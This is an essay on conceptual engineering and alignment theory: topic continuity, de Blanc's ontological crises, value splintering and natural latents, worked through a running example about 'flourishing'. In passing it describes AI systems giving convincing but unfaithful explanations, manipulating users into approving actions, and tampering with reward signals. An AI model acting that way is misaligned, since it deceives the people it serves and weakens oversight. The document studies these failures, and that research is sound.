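Cappelen is right that a concept's function is open to revision, but his theory gives designers little to test. If designers announced that flourishing consists in owning a boat, the announcement would be causally connected with earlier uses of the word, and people might well report that the designers had a silly view about flourishing. In a comment Cappelen quotes, the philosopher Tristram McPherson was tempted to accept the theory as an account of the ordinary phrase "same topic" and to conclude that the phrase is theoretically uninteresting.

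*Conceptual Change in Perspective* (2020) also finds Cappelen's account unexplanatory. It argues instead that speakers treat one another as saying the same thing when they are trying to understand the subject correctly. This would at least distinguish designers who are trying to understand flourishing from those who want an attractive label for something else.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, try to construct a more useful notion. They ask what people might reasonably want to keep when a word gets a new meaning. Applied to "flourishing", their list produces these questions:

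| What may continue | Question about the revision |
|---|---|
| Direct communication | Do people still understand one another when they use the word? |
| Substantive disputes | Do people who disagree about flourishing disagree about more than the word? |
| Reports of other people's views | Can we still use the word to report what earlier speakers believed? |
| Content | How much of what the word picked out does it still pick out? |
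| What mattered | Can people still use the word to think about what they cared about? |
| Inference | Do people still draw similar conclusions from "she is flourishing"? |

Each kind of continuity comes in degrees. The interests of the people in the conversation determine how much each kind counts and how much continuity is enough.

McPherson and Plunkett illustrate this with Peter Railton's proposed definition of what is good for a person, which is roughly what a nearly all-knowing and perfectly rational version of that person would want for the actual person. Suppose people could adopt this definition without confusion, but the word "good" then lost its old role in their decisions. People who rely on the word when deciding what to do would say the topic had changed, while people who mainly want smooth discussion would say it had not. According to McPherson and Plunkett, both groups would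 be right in their own conversations.

One worry is that people with bad aims could then influence what counts as the same topic. McPherson and Plunkett imagine a word that tends to produce racist inferences, and someone who insists that any meaning without those inferences changes the subject. They accept that this person's interests may affect whether "same topic" applies in that conversation. But they treat continuity of topic as one consideration among several, so a meaning's tendency to produce racist inferences still counts heavily against it, even if it preserves the topic. For designers, the lesson is to state what they want to preserve before they ask whether a restatement preserves it.

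### Which question people were asking

Kocurek replies more simply that even if every revision replaces one concept with another, it need not change the topic, because whether the topic changes depends on which question people were asking. He distinguishes a *conceptual tool*, such as a particular meaning, from a *conceptual role*, the job that a tool does, such as being the meaning of "planet". When the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, its members were asking which tool should fill that role, so a new definition answered their question directly. If they had been asking what to call the things that met the old definition, "classical planets" would have been an answer, and a new definition of "planet" would have changed the topic.

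Kocurek makes this precise with a model from the philosopher David Lewis. Let W be the set of possible worlds, the ways things could be. A topic is a *partition* of W, a division of its worlds into non-overlapping cells that together cover W. Two worlds share a cell if they are alike in everything the topic concerns. A claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and it is on topic if that set consists of whole cells. When the topic is the weather, "it is raining" is on topic because it is true in either all or none of the worlds in a given cell. "Aliens are invading" is off topic because it can be true in one world and false in another with the same weather.

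The same model applies to flourishing. The question is which rule "flourishing" should stand for, and we consider only the four rules that fitted the training examples: S (satisfied), C (has real options), "S and C", and "S or C". The topic has four cells, one for each choice. The proposal to adopt C is on topic because it corresponds to a single cell. The vaguer proposal to adopt some rule that excludes Ana is also on topic because it combines the cells for C and "S and C". A proposal to start calling satisfied people "content" is off topic because it leaves all four choices open.

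The boat rule would also be on topic if it were on the list of candidates. Kocurek accepts results like this. Somebody who suggests having dinner inside an active volcano has still answered the question of where to eat, though very badly. Staying on topic is therefore easy, and a valid reinterpretation also needs good reasons.

Kocurek's reply does not work for every question. A child who asks "What is a planet?" to fill in a worksheet wants a fact about what people currently call planets. An astronomer who asks it at the Union's meeting is inviting colleagues to decide how to use the word. A new definition answers only the astronomer's question. Kocurek compares this with a distinction in Belleri (2021), *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, between inquiries that must keep a word's current meaning and those that need not.

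The instruction "help people flourish" has the same ambiguity. It could refer to whatever people called flourishing at the time, in which case a new account may replace the goal, or to flourishing as best understood, in which case a new account can keep the same goal. Training examples alone do not determine which reading is intended, so designers who expect to revise their account have reason to state which one they mean.

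Treating two people as sharing a topic can also hide a *merely verbal* dispute, in which the parties seem to disagree only because they use a word differently. Knoll (2020), in *Verbal disputes and topic continuity*, warns that theories of topic continuity increase the danger of overlooking such disputes. She accepts this danger as a drawback of conceptual engineering and suggests that the main goal of conceptual engineering should be to change topics for the better.

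The system and its designers agree that Ana is satisfied and has few options, but the system classes her as flourishing and the designers do not. This dispute could be merely verbal. A well-known check, described in David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011), is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. The designers can still ask, without using the word "flourishing", whether the charity should widen Ana's options or keep her satisfied. If the system's answer differs from theirs, the dispute is not merely verbal.

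### Three tests of a valid reinterpretation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of topic continuity, but their debate suggests three tests that designers could use. None of these philosophers proposes the three as a set.

A revision should agree with the old account on the cases people were surest of, which is a practical form of Carnap's similarity requirement. The options account passes this test because it agrees with the satisfaction account about everyone in the training examples. The boat account fails because it excludes satisfied people with plenty of options who don't own a boat. Some bad accounts also pass, such as the proposal that flourishing people are those who do not complain. This proposal agrees with the old account about everyone in the training examples if those with neither satisfaction nor options all complained and nobody else did.

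A new account of a concept should also let people keep using it for the same purposes. Among other things, people use "flourishing" to decide whom to help and to judge whether the help worked. The options account serves these purposes, since a charity can find out what people are unable to do and try to change it. Under the complaints account, a charity could meet its target by frightening people into silence, so that account fails to serve them. Cappelen would object that people do countless things with a word, so it has no single function to preserve. Designers can meet this objection by stating which use they have in mind.

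Finally, the reasons for a revision should be ones that users of the old account could accept, given their other beliefs. Sen's argument has this form. Someone who equates flourishing with satisfaction may also think it is bad for people when hardship wears them down until they stop wanting anything better. These beliefs are in tension, and giving up the satisfaction account is one way to resolve that tension. A committed hedonist might resolve it differently, so the test requires only that users of the old account *could* accept the reasons. Complaints are easy to count, but that is not such a reason for adopting the complaints account, because it does not show that flourishing was ever about complaints.

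The designers' revision works less well for Ben, who counts as flourishing under it even though he is dissatisfied. If he is dissatisfied because he is depressed, a charity that relied on this account would overlook somebody who needs help. Sen's reasons concern people like Ana and don't support the verdict on Ben. The rule "S and C" agrees with the old account on the clear cases and corrects the verdict on Ana, but doesn't count Ben as flourishing. A system that accepted the designers' verdict on Ana but questioned their verdict on Ben could therefore be reasoning well.

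The tests can conflict. Before modern zoology, whales were clear cases of fish, so excluding them fails the test of clear cases, even though there are good reasons to exclude them. Sometimes the function itself needs to change. Haslanger argues that marriage, as people long practised it, also served to marginalise same-sex couples, and nobody who objected to that function would want a revision to preserve it. Earlier users of a word can also be poor judges of reasons. McPherson and Plunkett observe that these users may be confused about what mattered in their own use of the word, and see no reason to let them decide for everyone else.

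When the tests conflict, clear cases probably deserve the least weight, since a revision may correct some of them. But if it overturned nearly all of them, there would be little basis for saying it was about the same thing. Reasons deserve the most weight, although they are the hardest to check because a bad revision can have a persuasive argument behind it.

### Concepts that divide after training

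Designers may also have to revise a concept because the world has changed. Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that AI systems can themselves cause such changes.

In one of the paper's examples, designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing, and it may give these instead of faithful ones. In the other example, an assistant learns to obtain people's consent, meaning their explicit approval. As it becomes part of their lives and builds rapport with them, they come to approve actions they would otherwise have refused. They still approve explicitly, but the assistant may have manipulated them into doing so.

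Spizzirri uses the term *extended frame problem* for the general difficulty that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in situations the system's own operation creates. This is one part of the "specification trap". The other parts are that facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose, and that human values are plural and often have no common measure. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for each part undermine one another.

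According to Spizzirri, retraining can in principle correct for an ordinary change in the distribution of situations, but retraining on new preference data does not solve the problem of a divided concept, because people express the new preferences in the old conceptual vocabulary.

This claim is too strong, because the examples look much like ordinary goal misgeneralisation. Spizzirri maintains that the distinction between clear and faithful explanations did not exist when the designers encoded the value. But people have long known that a fluent explanation can be false, and courts have long set aside agreements obtained through undue influence. The training data may simply have lacked cases that separated clear explanations from faithful ones, or approval from free choice.

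New preference data can supply those cases. A person comparing two explanations needs no new word to prefer the faithful one. In the flourishing example, if people label Ana as not flourishing, only two of the four rules remain, C and "S and C". If they also label Ben as flourishing, only C remains. Two labels in the old vocabulary are enough here, although a realistic concept would need many more. The CoinRun agent likewise improved once a few of its training levels had the coin somewhere else.

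Retraining fails when the people who supply the preferences cannot see the difference. People who read only an explanation cannot tell whether it is faithful, so they will keep rewarding clear ones. Consent is a harder case because users whose trust the assistant has cultivated will probably approve of its conduct, and retraining on their approval would make the problem worse. More data of the same kind would not help, but better evidence or more independent judges might.

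Elsewhere in the paper, Spizzirri takes the milder view that continual updating is "the right direction", but that each round of retraining produces another fixed target, "a fresher dead snapshot". This is a fair complaint about delay, because somebody has to notice that a concept has divided before anyone can collect the right data, and meanwhile the system keeps using the old criterion. Explaining the new concept in a conversation only helps temporarily, since the next conversation starts from the same trained system.

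Spizzirri's alternative is an *open specification*, in which a system revises its objective and its value concepts through continuing interaction with people. Updating the system's parameters during use would not be enough if its objective and concepts stayed fixed. The paper presents no experiment with such a system. Spizzirri also concedes that the system's values might diverge from human values in ways that are hard to predict or detect, and that the process might be open to manipulation.

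People overseeing an open system would need to distinguish a valid reinterpretation from drift. An account of transparency that requires faithful explanations passes all three tests. It matches the old account on explanations that are both clear and true, and it serves the same purpose of finding out why a system acted as it did. People who valued clear explanations would also have reason to accept it once they learned that some of them were false. Spizzirri suggests that researchers could in principle look inside a model to see whether its value concepts are changing for good reasons, but acknowledges that current methods cannot do this for the most capable models.

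## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

So far, the designers and the system have described Ana in the same terms and disagreed only about whether she is flourishing. A system that keeps learning may also replace those terms. If its goal depends on categories that its new model of the world lacks, it has to work out what the goal now requires. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* and proposed a way to resolve it.

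De Blanc assumes that an agent's goal is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state the world could be in according to the agent's model. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal does too. But in quantum physics atoms are not clearly bounded objects, and a quantum model may not mention them. An agent that adopts such a model may predict the world better and still be unable to tell which of the predicted states to aim for.

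People can go through something similar. The LessWrong forum's entry on the term gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose aims then stop making sense. It also warns that an AI system's ontology could change without anyone noticing until something went wrong.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, does this by maximising the reward it receives through its sensors. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. Designers also can't always write the goal directly into the agent's later model, because they may not understand a model learned from experience. He therefore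 wants them to state the goal in a simple model they understand and use a systematic procedure to translate it into other models.

### A map from new states to old ones

Let U(i) be the value of state i in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. The map is probabilistic. For each new state s, it gives a probability φ(i | s) that s corresponds to old state i, and these probabilities add up to 1. The value of the new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities:

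U₁(s) = Σᵢ φ(i | s) · U(i)

Suppose the old model has two states, worth 1 and 0. If φ maps a new state to the first with probability 0.75 and to the second with probability 0.25, the new state is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

The result depends entirely on φ. De Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine φ, not the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to a one-to-one match. He expects some resemblance because both models describe the same reality.

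He makes this precise for models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, and the world enters a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent observes only a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the current state.

De Blanc then adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) With good maps, either model can be used in place of the other. If φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates that prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give matching sensor readings.

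To measure how close two predictions are, de Blanc uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical, and large when Q gives very low probability to something that is likely under P. If P is (0.5, 0.5) and Q is (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. De Blanc uses a model's direct predictions as P and the predictions that pass through the maps as Q.

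Let T(x) be a model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and A its table of probabilities for sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ ψT₀(x)φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)ψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the divergences of the tables' columns. (The formula printed in the paper applies both maps in the sensor terms, which the sizes of the tables rule out. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.) The utility function U appears nowhere in the expression. De Blanc chooses the maps purely for prediction, and only then uses φ to transfer the values.

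He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs ended at different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

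| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition.

That goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on old square 3 instead. That square was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the longer corridor these are different squares. The map gives a value of 1 to new square 4, which is next to the end, and about 0.5 to new square 3. The designers might have cared about the distance from the left or from the right, but the map gives more value to the square that preserves the distance from the right because of how the two corridor models make predictions.

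De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the four old squares but less so of the five new ones, where the middle square comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

### What a good map can still get wrong

The probabilities for each new state add up to 1, so an agent that uses this method can always calculate an average. It therefore gets a value for every state of every new model, even if its old goal no longer makes sense. Suppose its goal concerned the ether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. After adopting a physics without ether, the agent would still assign a value to each state and act on those values.

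The minimised sum stays large when the match is bad, but de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should stop and ask for help. The sum would also be an unreliable warning, because it measures how much the two models' predictions differ overall, and those differences may have nothing to do with the goal.

Averaging also loses information. A new state worth 0.5 may correspond with certainty to a mediocre old state, or it may be equally likely to correspond to the best old state or the worst, and designers would want to know which. An average also cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one. If the agent discovered a way for people's lives to go better than anything in its old model, it could not value that outcome above the best old state.

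Two maps can predict equally well but give an agent different goals. Suppose an agent has a button that turns a lamp in the next room on or off. It wants the lamp on, but none of its sensor readings depend on the lamp. It then adopts a new model in which the circuit next door is in state X or state Y, and the button switches between them. One map matches X with "on" and Y with "off", and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every prediction exactly, so de Blanc's sum is zero for each. But the agent will try to keep the circuit in X if it uses the first map and in Y if it uses the second.

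The designers may know which state lights the lamp, but neither model contains that information. Most things people care about leave more evidence than this lamp does, and that evidence would rule out one of the maps. The same problem arises whenever something that matters a great deal to people has little effect on the agent's predictions.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to open the discussion. The method applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when their states vary continuously.

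He also questions whether uncertainty about which model is correct differs from uncertainty about which state the world is in. One could instead build a single large model, give values to only some of its states and have the agent extend them to the rest. An ontological crisis would then become the problem behind goal misgeneralisation, which is that many different extensions fit the same examples.

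*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests another approach for agents that learn their own models. Designers specify the objects that matter, and the agent applies its goal to whatever in its learned model matches the specification. This requires some assumptions about the environment, as the paper acknowledges. The search for a match can fail, so the agent could in principle discover that its goal no longer refers to anything. It could also find several matches, and somebody would then have to choose between them.

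### Concepts that splinter

A goal can stop fitting the world without any change in physics. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart was easy to check and always went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medicine later made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be up and about the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would count heart-transplant patients as dead and arrest their surgeons.

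In *Value extrapolation, concept extrapolation, model splintering*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) use the term *model splintering* for when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in another. *Value splintering* occurs when a goal, reward or preference becomes invalid as a result. For example, the old concept of death splinters once stopped hearts can be restarted, and so does the goal "prevent deaths". They call the remedy *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the concept to the new setting. Researchers have also tried to train systems to do this.

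These definitions are based on the idea that most concepts are labels for bundles of features that usually occur together. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies this idea to happiness, whose features include a feeling, genuine smiles, certain brain chemicals and a tendency to say "I am happy" in surveys. They also include things people take for granted, such as having a continuous identity. People whose faces are paralysed can be happy without smiling. It is less clear whether someone who cannot form new memories can be "truly" happy, and the post treats this as a judgement call.

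In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places all these changes on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car is still a car after a change of colour, which has one obvious answer. At the other end is the replacement of a whole ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do. His examples show that an old concept can have one successor, several or none:

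| Old concept | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Energy in Newton's physics | One clear successor in relativity |
| Temperature, as in "it feels hot today" | A quantity in physics and a feeling that neuroscience studies |
| Air and fire as elements in ancient Greek physics | No real successor, though the prediction that a stone will fall into a pond survived |

Filan objects to the last example because we still talk about air and fire and mostly agree about what they are. The objection is fair for everyday purposes, so whether a concept has survived depends partly on what people want to do with it. De Blanc's method would return a value even when the old concept has several successors or none.

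Armstrong also describes to Filan a mathematical version of splintering. A model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values, and researchers compare two models by translating the distributions back and forth. For example, the ideal gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature. If a gas consists of one type of atom, a model of bouncing atoms can reproduce those laws statistically, and the new model only refines the old one. If there are several types, the two models' predictions may differ, which reveals errors in the old model. Like de Blanc's comparison, this one concerns predictions. Armstrong is unsure whether his formalism is useful except as an aid to thought, and he concedes in his slides that it leaves transitions between models hard to understand.

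One reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post asked how splintering differs from familiar problems in machine learning, such as many predictors fitting the same data. The difference seems small for small changes. Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a variation on out-of-distribution failure, and one of their examples is CoinRun. The idea is more useful for large changes, where the people who would label new examples may not know the right answer either.

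Unlike de Blanc's method, the one in *Reward splintering for AI design* includes a way to detect that a goal has become ambiguous. The system keeps several candidate rewards that fit its labelled examples. It then compares how well it could do by pursuing each candidate separately with how well it could do by pursuing a weighted mixture. A large gap means the candidates now conflict, so the system should act cautiously or ask people for more information.

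Suppose the charity can afford only one of two programmes for Ana. The first keeps her satisfied, scoring 1 for satisfaction and 0 for options. The second widens her options but makes her less satisfied, scoring 0 for satisfaction and 1 for options. Pursuing each candidate separately would score 1 on each, for an average of 1. Either programme scores 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two candidates, so the gap is 0.5. If some programme achieved both aims, the gap would be zero and the system could go ahead without asking.

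This helps only if the system still treats both candidates as possible meanings of its goal. If satisfaction is the only candidate left, the system will not detect a conflict in Ana's case.

### When people do not know what they want

According to the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), the corridor example and most other examples of ontological crises have obvious answers. The post also gives a case that its author does not know how he would want to resolve. Armstrong constructs a case of the same kind, in which a company's chief executive is an AI that learned to maximise stock value from examples of good and bad decisions.

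In one hypothetical case, the system avoids crude failures such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it redirects the company towards making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, that act as assistants and companions, and it plans everything that follows. Shareholders receive prototypes at their annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears, which brings them prestige. The bears are also good listeners and manage their owners' online accounts so well that the owners become more popular.

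The system has let the share price fall to zero and rewarded the shareholders in another way. Armstrong thinks people can assess this part of the problem by comparing the value of the bears with the value of the lost shares. It is harder to say whether anyone should make such bears. Armstrong is uneasy about the human tissue but thinks he could support or oppose making them, depending on what the bears prefer and whether they can suffer. He chose the case because it lies outside both the system's training examples and the range of situations, real or imagined, about which most people have formed preferences.

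He describes human values in such cases as "under- (but not un-)defined". People can reach a view by comparing the bears to pets or servants, but the view may depend on which comparison occurs to them first. The designers then have no settled preference for the system to recover. It could ask them, but its phrasing might determine their answer.

A map like de Blanc's would conceal the fact that nobody had decided how much the bears matter. If the old model contained pets, products and people, φ might match a bear to a pet with probability 0.6, a product with 0.3 and a person with 0.1. The resulting value would look precise.

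Armstrong is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because he thinks that people's extensions of their values tend not to fail disastrously. He infers that a superintelligent system must learn to extend moral values in a similar way. In the interview with Filan, he gives the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as an example of a successful extension. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who already accept votes for women will judge that the extension succeeded. Armstrong also acknowledges that extensions can fail in practice, and that people are more likely than AI systems to extend their values into something actively evil.

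When several extensions of a goal are plausible, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of them. For example, few people can say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or without people. Filan objects that some extensions are exact opposites. A person who wants a high bank balance might want it high for ever, or high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. After that point, the two goals have nothing in common to mix. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore such a reversal unless there is evidence for it, but accepts that mixing does not work for strictly opposed values.

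A charity can often combine different accounts of flourishing, because it can usually give people some satisfaction and some options. The accounts conflict more deeply over Ana's contentment. One might treat it as a benefit to her, and another as part of the damage poverty has done. No compromise between these two would be clearly good on both accounts.

### When the facts stay the same

An ontological crisis begins with a discovery about the world, but the designers' new account of flourishing need not involve any discovery about Ana. She is just as satisfied as before and has just as few options. The old and new models are therefore identical. By de Blanc's own requirement, φ must match their states one to one, and here it matches each state with itself, so every value stays the same:

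| Person | Value when flourishing is satisfaction | Value after de Blanc's translation | Value the designers now want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, with options | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana: satisfied, few options | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: dissatisfied, many options | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system could thus keep its goal through every change in its model of physics and still ignore a new account of flourishing. De Blanc designed his method to preserve a goal, so this is not a defect in it. To produce the last column, a map would have to match Ana with old states in which the person is dissatisfied, and Ben with old states in which the person is satisfied. If the model predicts that satisfied people will report satisfaction and dissatisfied people will not, such a map predicts badly and the method rejects it. The designers must therefore change the utility function, or treat their new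 account as evidence about what the function should have been.

Value splintering fits this case somewhat better, because satisfaction and options always went together in the training examples but don't in Ana's case. But Gorman and Armstrong define value splintering as a result of a change in the world model, and the system may have known about people like Ana all along. If so, its world model hasn't changed, and the examples of its goal never included her.

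*Reward splintering for AI design* distinguishes between using a label to describe the world and using it to state a goal. When people use "happiness" only to describe, dividing it into kinds lets them describe the world more accurately. But if designers decide that people who cannot form new memories are not truly happy, an AI system with the goal of increasing happiness may sacrifice those people's happiness to other aims.

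The same is true of flourishing. Reclassifying Ana as not flourishing directs help towards her if the charity's goal is to help people who are not flourishing, but takes protection away from her if its goal is to protect people who are. Designers who revise the account of flourishing need to check which instructions use the word, even if the revision is sound.

The post also recommends asking why the label mattered. People value happiness as an inner state, so if smiles stop matching feelings, a system should go by the feelings. This is much like asking for reasons that users of the old account could accept. Comparing two models' predictions cannot supply such reasons, because both may predict everything correctly.

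Armstrong's most recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that nobody can define flourishing or suffering rigorously across all possible futures, although "prevent human suffering" still has a meaning that people can extend to new cases. It adds that a strongly optimising system will seek out strange cases, where it can score well on its stated goal without achieving what people wanted. In a follow-up post, Armstrong (2026) lists solutions to the components of value generalisation among the results a small research team would still have to produce.

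All this theory also assumes that a system's goal is separate enough from its model of the world that somebody could translate or replace the goal. De Blanc's agents are designed that way, but a trained network such as the CoinRun agent, which just learned to run to the right, may not have such a separate goal.

Some revisions change both the system's model of the world and what it is meant to value. If the designers restated flourishing in terms of brain states, the system would have to work out which brain states correspond to satisfaction and to having options, and also stop treating satisfaction as the goal. It might do the first without the second, and so talk fluently about brain states while still pursuing satisfaction. The designers could then easily mistake its new vocabulary for acceptance of their account.

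## When two sets of concepts can be translated into each other

De Blanc's method returns a translation between two world models even if no good one exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a good translation must exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but may use different concepts.

Two models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still have completely different internal structures, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, concepts seem to match more often than this suggests. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word is likely to mean. Researchers also find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee such a match.

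### Two models of the same coins

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent's concepts as latent variables in its model.

Suppose a mint makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 1,000. Agent A explains the results by the coin's type. Agent B explains them by which of four equally productive machines made the coin. Machines 1 and 2 make the 30% coins, and machines 3 and 4 make the 70% coins. Both agents give the same probability to every sequence of flips, although A's model contains no machines.

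Anyone who knows the machine can work out the type, so B's concept determines A's, but A's does not determine B's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when A can be sure, without knowing which concepts B uses, that its own concept is a function of B's.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations, here the two batches, and let Λ be a latent variable. The agents must agree on the probabilities of the observations, so that P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂). Two conditions then matter:

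- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, neither part of the observations gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part is enough on its own to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The coin's type satisfies mediation exactly, since the flips of a coin of known type are independent. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy. A batch contains about 300 heads for one type and about 700 for the other, with a standard deviation of roughly 14, so either batch alone almost certainly reveals the type by whether it has more than 500 heads. The machine satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because no number of flips can distinguish machine 1 from machine 2.

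### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A's latent satisfies redundancy and B's satisfies mediation, then A's latent is a function of B's. The two parts of the observations share information only through B's latent, so anything that can be learned from each part alone must already be in it.

When the conditions hold exactly, the proof takes a few steps:

1. Fix B's latent at one of its values. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
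2. f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁, and f₂(X₂) depends only on X₂, so these two quantities are independent as well.
3. By redundancy, both quantities equal A's latent, so they always equal each other.
4. If they could vary, knowing one would help to predict the other, and they would not be independent. They must therefore be constant.
5. A's latent thus has a single possible value for each value of B's, which makes it a function of B's.

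A second theorem covers the opposite direction. Suppose A's latent satisfies mediation, and A wants a guarantee that it is a function of any mediating latent B might use. B could use X₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. A's latent must then be a function of X₁. B could also use X₂, so A's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it therefore satisfies redundancy. Natural latents are thus the only mediating latents with this guarantee.

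If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts of the observations, each agent's latent is a function of the other's. The agents then have the same concept, perhaps under different names.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Few interesting concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X₁. A latent satisfies redundancy to within ε_red if this remaining uncertainty is at most ε_red for each part. The error in mediation, ε_med, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc uses to compare predictions. The theorem then becomes

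H(A's latent | B's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The worked example uses a coin whose chance of heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. B's latent is the bias, and A's is the majority in the first batch. Flips of a coin with a known bias are independent, so ε_med is zero.

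The first batch's majority satisfies redundancy only approximately. The first batch determines it exactly, but the second may have a different majority if the coin is nearly fair. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between 0.47 and 0.53. That has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty in that range is about one bit, which gives a rough estimate of 0.06 bits overall.

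The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058). Only one of the two batches contributes error, so a more careful count reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low entropy always means that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does for a yes/no concept, because the error rate of the best guess is at most half the entropy in bits. Anyone who knows the bias can therefore guess the majority with an error rate below 3%.

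Dividing the observations into more parts makes the bound worse, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations. The bound also assumes that the agents agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations. The theorems can fail if the agents disagree even slightly, which is a serious restriction when one agent is a person and the other a trained network.

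### Concepts that fail a condition

In the example of the coin with an unknown bias, neither the majority nor the exact bias is strictly a natural latent. The majority fails mediation because knowing that most flips were heads leaves open whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time, so a first batch with 950 heads is still a good reason to expect about 950 in the second. On a rough calculation, the first batch still provides almost three bits of information about the second once the majority is known. The exact bias fails redundancy because a batch of 1,000 flips cannot distinguish a bias of 0.700 from one of 0.701.

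A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives a more familiar example. Suppose the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. But you still don't know the temperature exactly, so it fails the redundancy condition. A coarser concept, whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, can satisfy both conditions, but only if goose pimples appear in roughly the same range.

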